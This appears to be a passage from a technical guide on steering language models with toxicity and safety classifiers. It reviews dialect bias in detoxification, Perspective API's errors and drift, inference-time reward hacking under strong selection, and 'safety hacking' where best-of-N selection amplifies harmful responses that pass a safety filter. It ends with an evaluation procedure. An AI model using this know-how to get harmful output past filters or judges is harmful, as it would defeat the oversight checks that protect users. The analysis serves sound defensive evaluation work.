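Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in GPT-2 Medium soon after the first steering methods appeared. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, they tested four methods: fine-tuning the model on non-toxic comments, steering it with PPLM, steering it with GeDi, and drawing ten texts and keeping the one that a classifier rated least toxic. All four relied on the same collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

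The researchers then measured the perplexity of harmless tweets under the altered models. A large increase means that the model has become much less likely to write such text. One set of tweets was in African-American English (AAE), and another contained equivalents in what the study calls White-Aligned English (WAE). A third set mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the WAE tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned identities.

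Stronger steering made the bias worse, as expected from the arithmetic above. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on WAE tweets. The ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength.

Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the altered models with continuations from the original. More than 80% found GeDi's less relevant to the topic. All the methods did worse on topic, fluency and style after AAE prompts than after WAE prompts, and workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topic relevance only half as often. The comparison used only 50 prompts per dialect, and some of the overall loss of quality occurred because the classifiers were trained on comments but applied to tweets. But that mismatch affected both dialects, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

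Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the classifier's training labels. Annotators who don't know African American English (AAE) misjudge it as toxic, so the classifier learns to associate the dialect with toxicity. It also learns to associate words for minorities with toxicity, because many toxic comments are directed at them.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to reduce toxicity in a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and compared automatic scores with human ratings. The automatic scores came from Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The first method removed training documents that Perspective scored above a cutoff, and the strictest cutoff left only 22% of documents. The second drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01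 for toxicity, or the least toxic one if none qualified. The third was PPLM.

For non-toxic prompts, the original model's toxicity probability, again measured over 25 continuations, was 44%. Selecting among continuations lowered it to 5%, and adding the strictest data filter lowered it to 1%. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity and ranked them in much the same order as Perspective did.

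Raters agreed less with Perspective on continuations that it still scored above 0.75. They found far fewer of these toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew with the strength of the intervention. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false positives. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Welbl and colleagues also used AAE and WAE tweets as prompts. In the table, the automatic figure is the toxicity probability, and the human figure is the average rating on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 1, with its standard error.

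| Model | Automatic, AAE | Automatic, WAE | Human, AAE | Human, WAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 59% | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Strictest data filter | 22% | 14% | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

The model's continuations of AAE prompts received higher toxicity scores from Perspective, both before and after filtering. The human raters found no clear difference, but they rated only 100 continuations per cell, and the standard errors are too large to rule out a moderate gap.

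Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting harmless text about or by minorities. Welbl and colleagues found that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rose for every group, but more for text about female actors than about male actors, and more for African American English than for White-Aligned English. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards.

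A small increase in loss would not have shown that the model was unbiased. Suppose a filter lets each text about women through with a probability of only 1%. After rescaling, each of those texts is still at least 1% as likely as before, so its total loss rises by at most −log(0.01), or 4.6. For a 100-token text, that is at most 0.046 per token, compared with a starting loss of about 3.4. The model would almost never write about women, yet its average loss would barely change. A large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, but a small gap is only weak evidence against it.

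### Evidence on more recent classifiers

Both 2021 studies used older models and tested only English. More recent work suggests that dialect bias has persisted. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged text resembling AAE, even when it contained no explicit mention of race. It also cites a finding that reward models are 4% less accurate on average for text in African American Language. The paper reports these results secondhand and doesn't give the size of the disparity in flagging. A 4% loss of accuracy is modest, but a reward model's errors enter the exponent of the weight, so strong steering would magnify them.

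*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the toxicity classifier Perspective. The classifier flags people who argue against hate speech and people who reclaim slurs for themselves, and it misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. When Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared its scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, the best possible threshold gave an F1 score of only 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Incivility isn't the same as toxicity, so the low score partly reflects using the classifier for the wrong task. Developers make the same mistake if they use a toxicity score to detect dangerous instructions, which can be polite.

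The two papers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are probabilities. Welbl and colleagues call them calibrated, so a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues say the scores don't correspond to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised them against data in which half the texts were toxic. Both could be right, since a score calibrated on a half-toxic collection overstates the risk in mostly harmless text.

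A difference in toxicity rates between the classifier's calibration data and the base model's text matters when the score is used as a weight. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a collection that is half toxic, but only 5% of the base model's text is toxic. Correcting for this with Bayes' rule means multiplying the odds of toxicity by 5/95. In the dialect example, the harmfulness scores of 0.30 and 0.05 become 0.022 and 0.003. The correction raises the dialect's share from 7.6% to 9.8% with the plain score, and from 2.4% to 9.2% with the fifth power.

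This correction would remove most of the group bias without any retraining, but it weakens the steering. After the correction, a text with a harmfulness score of 0.9 has only a 32% chance of being harmful, so its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.68. A developer who finds this weight too lenient needs a classifier that separates harmful and harmless text better. Treating the uncorrected score as a probability hides this problem and puts the dialect's speakers at a disadvantage.

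### Why strong selection finds the misses

Increasing the steering strength doesn't reliably remove harmful responses that the classifier misses. Suppose 5% of the base model's responses are harmful. The classifier gives nine tenths of them a harmlessness score of 0, but mistakes the rest for harmless and gives them 0.99. Harmless responses score 0.95. The proportion of harmful responses that the sampler returns then depends on the power to which it raises the score.

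| Strength | Remaining harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.64% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 25% |

The weights remove the recognised harmful text at every strength, so increasing the strength only favours text scoring 0.99 over text scoring 0.95, and all the text scoring 0.99 is harmful. Reward-augmented decoding used strengths of up to 100 in its toxicity experiment, but with exponential weights. In this example, an exponential weight of strength 100 would leave 22% of the text harmful.

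Real harmless responses vary in score, and many would score above 0.99. The problem arises only if harmful responses are overrepresented among the very highest scores. This is plausible for a toxicity classifier, because a harmless answer about a murder trial contains language that resembles abuse, while fluent, polite instructions for a crime may not.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives conditions for this kind of failure. The paper ranks the base model's responses by approximate reward and examines how the true reward changes along that ranking. If the true reward rises with rank at both the bottom and the top, stronger selection always helps. If it falls at both ends, any selection hurts. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, selection helps at first and then does harm, which is reward hacking. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, stronger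 selection first lowers the true reward and then raises it.

Best-of-n sampling gives a simple example. Let u be a response's rank, from 0 for the lowest approximate reward to 1 for the highest, and let the true reward be u − u^10/2. The true reward follows the rank closely for most responses but drops sharply near the top. The selected response's average true reward is 0.45 with one draw and 0.58 with two, and it peaks at 0.67 with six. With 100 draws it falls to 0.54, although the approximate reward has risen throughout.

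According to the theorem, the average true reward has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This claim is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the bottom half of the ranking, 0 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 1 from the 90th to the 99.99th, and 0 above that. With best-of-n, the average is 0.60 with one draw, 0.40 with three, 0.99 with 50 and 0.37 with 10,000, so it has two turning points. The claim holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Developers can't assume this, so measuring the whole curve is safer than stopping at the first peak.

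The paper addresses this by choosing the selection strength with HedgeTune. For resampling with exponential weights, the best strength is the one at which the approximate reward no longer correlates with the true reward among the selected responses. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the approximate reward was correct except for the top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. When only the top 5% were misscored, HedgeTune achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n from around 50 draws onward.

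The paper also proposes best-of-Poisson, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. It has only one setting to tune, and it closely approximates the ideal exponential target if the rewards are uniformly distributed. Both methods limit how far the sampler relies on the classifier, without making the classifier more accurate or changing its ranking of responses. In experiments where the approximate reward was always misleading, the best setting was no steering.

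### Combining a safety filter with a reward model

Many systems use a safety classifier to reject harmful responses and a reward model to choose the best of those that remain. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the errors of the two models can reinforce each other. The paper's system draws N responses, discards those that fail the safety classifier and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. Safety hacking occurs when the returned response is harmful despite having passed the classifier.

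The chance that the system returns a harmful response that passes the filter, a failure called safety hacking, depends on the highest rewards among the responses that pass. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are harmful, pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe response. The system returns one of these whenever it draws one, so the chance is 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. If the share is 0.1% instead, the system reaches the same chance with about ten times as many draws. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking can become almost certain even when the average errors of the reward and safety models are arbitrarily small.

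A simulation illustrates this. In it, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are harmful and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The harmful responses have a lower true reward (0.2 against 0.8), but the reward model's errors on them are five times as large. The share of returned responses that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws.

Wachi and colleagues ran their main experiment with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, on 714 test prompts from three collections designed to elicit harmful responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the responses, and a separate model, the HarmBench classifier, labeled the selected responses as harmful or not.

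| Result | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful with 1 draw | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Harmful with 256 draws | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe response had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A harmful response outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

(The last two rows break down the results for 256 draws and may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The first row is an estimate of how much harm remains when a recent safety classifier is the only filter. On these prompts, 9.1% of the responses that passed were harmful, even though the filter required a safety score of at least 0.95. This percentage is not Llama Guard's miss rate, and it would probably be lower for ordinary users, whose prompts lead to far fewer harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the 9.1% may be harmless.

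Drawing more responses made the output more harmful when the reward model was Beaver and less harmful when it was Skywork. The responses, the filter and the judge were identical, so the difference must come from the reward models. Beaver's reward for the selected responses also kept rising while GPT-5 mini, which judged both safety and quality, rated them lower. A different filter, ShieldGemma 2B, produced the same pattern with a smaller increase in harm.

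As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling. The method limits the reward to a fixed range and gives each response that passes the filter a weight of (reward − cutoff)/β, or zero if the reward is below the cutoff. It sets the cutoff so that the weights average 1, which means no weight can exceed 1 + range/β. For a range of 4 and β = 1, the maximum is 5, whereas an exponential weight could be 55 times as large for the highest reward as for the lowest.

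This limits how much selection can amplify the filter's misses, however many responses the program draws. If a share k of the responses that pass the filter is harmful, the harmful share of the output is at most k + √(range/β × k × (1 − k)). This limit is loose, at 21% for k = 1% and the same settings.

The method also can't identify the harmful responses, so it doesn't bring the harmful rate below k unless the reward model scores safe responses higher. With Skywork and 256 draws, it produced 8.7% harmful responses, compared with 6.8% from taking the response with the highest reward. Limiting selection lowers the harmful rate when the reward model gives higher scores to the harmful responses that the filter missed, but raises it when safe responses score higher. A developer has to test which case applies.

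The theory covers only independent draws of whole responses. Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods that repeatedly steer a response towards high scores as the model writes it may amplify the classifier's misses more strongly, but they don't test this. Token-level reweighting and sequential Monte Carlo are both such methods.

### Errors in measuring the result

A classifier can't measure how many harmful responses it misses. In the first example, the true rate of harmful output is 0.55%, but the filter's own classifier would measure a rate of zero, because every response in the output has already passed it.

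An independent classifier is better but can also mislead. If it has the same 10% miss rate and 5% false-positive rate but makes its mistakes on different texts, it flags 9.25% of the unfiltered responses and 5.5% of the filtered ones. That looks like a reduction of about 40%, when the real reduction is about 90%. The share of its flags that are correct falls from 49% before filtering to 9% afterwards, because little harmful text remains but there is as much harmless text as before to misjudge. This would explain why Welbl and colleagues found mostly false positives among the high-scoring texts from their strongest interventions.

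If the judge's error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered as

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f)

Here that is (0.0547 − 0.05)/0.85, or 0.55%. But the result is very sensitive to f, the judge's false-positive rate on steered text. Assuming a rate of 4% instead of 5% would raise the estimate to 1.7%. Human ratings of the steered text are therefore necessary.

Using a different model isn't enough to make a judge independent. Welbl and colleagues deliberately selected continuations with a classifier other than Perspective, but both classifiers were trained on online comments labelled for toxicity. A related judge might miss 80% of the harmful responses that got past the filter, instead of 10%. Hartmann and colleagues describe a wider version of the problem, in which Perspective is used to label training data, remove text from that data and then grade the resulting models,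 so a model gets a better grade for sharing Perspective's errors.

A judge can also change between experiments. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, the standard collection of prompts for detoxification research. The published scores dated from before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts classed as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were the same. (The paper calls this a 49% reduction, but the counts give 46%.)

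Rescoring the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old, changed the measured share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the ranking of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. The average worst-case toxicity measured for UDDIA, a detoxification method, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although its outputs had not changed.

The same problem may affect comparisons between steering methods. DExperts has a toxicity probability of 13% in its own paper but 7.5% in the CAIF paper a year later, with nearly the same perplexity, probably because the two papers scored the same texts with different versions of Perspective. Both papers rank GPT-2, GeDi and DExperts in the same order, and Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring left the relative positions of most of the older methods nearly unchanged. But comparing a baseline from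 the DExperts paper with a new result from the CAIF paper would make the new method look much better than it is.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users migrate to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to study the classifier's errors after the shutdown but not score new outputs. Hartmann's group also reports that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so it would have missed harm later in a long response.

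### A test procedure

The following procedure separates the harm that steering removes from the errors of the classifier that guides it.

1. Generate responses to the same prompts with the base model and the steered model, using the strength and number of draws planned for actual use. Repeat this at a lower and a higher strength, because over-selection may appear only at the higher one.
2. Score all the responses with an independent classifier, trained on different data from the one that guides the sampler. Record its version and the date. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it with every new evaluation. If the control scores change, all earlier results need rescoring.
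3. Ask people to rate a sample without telling them which model wrote each response. They should rate most of the responses that the independent classifier flags and a random sample of the rest, and the analysis should weight the ratings to restore the original proportions.
4. Report false positives, misses and quality separately for each dialect, language and identity group. Pairs of texts with the same meaning in two dialects, like those of Xu and colleagues, are the clearest test.
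5. Compare the two models on prompts to which the base model already responds safely.

The random sample in the third step has to be large because harmful responses are rare among those the independent classifier doesn't flag. Suppose the steered model writes 10,000 responses, of which 55 are harmful, and the independent classifier flags 547. Raters check all the flagged responses and find about 50 harmful ones. The other five or so are among the 9,453 unflagged responses, and a random sample of 500 would probably contain none of them. Finding none in 500 rules out a rate above about 0.6% among unflagged responses (with 95% confidence, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). The raters can therefore conclude only that less than about 1.1% of all responses are harmful, which is twice the true rate. Oversampling responses that the guiding classifier scores highly saves work in other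 studies, but it does not help here because the harmful responses that classifier misses have low scores.

Comparing false-positive rates between groups also requires many ratings. An evaluation needs about 430 harmless texts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10%. The raters should include people who speak the dialect or language being tested, since unfamiliarity with African American English was one source of the biased labels.

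On prompts that were already safe, a perfect classifier would give every response the same weight and steering would change nothing. Any systematic difference in helpfulness, subject or style therefore comes from the classifier's errors or from an approximate sampler. A limit on unnecessary interventions controls how often such changes happen, but people have to compare the responses to judge how much the changes matter. The prompts for these comparisons should include grim but legitimate subjects and harmless questions in several dialects. Comparing two sets of responses from the unsteered model would also help, because random sampling alone makes responses to the same prompt differ.
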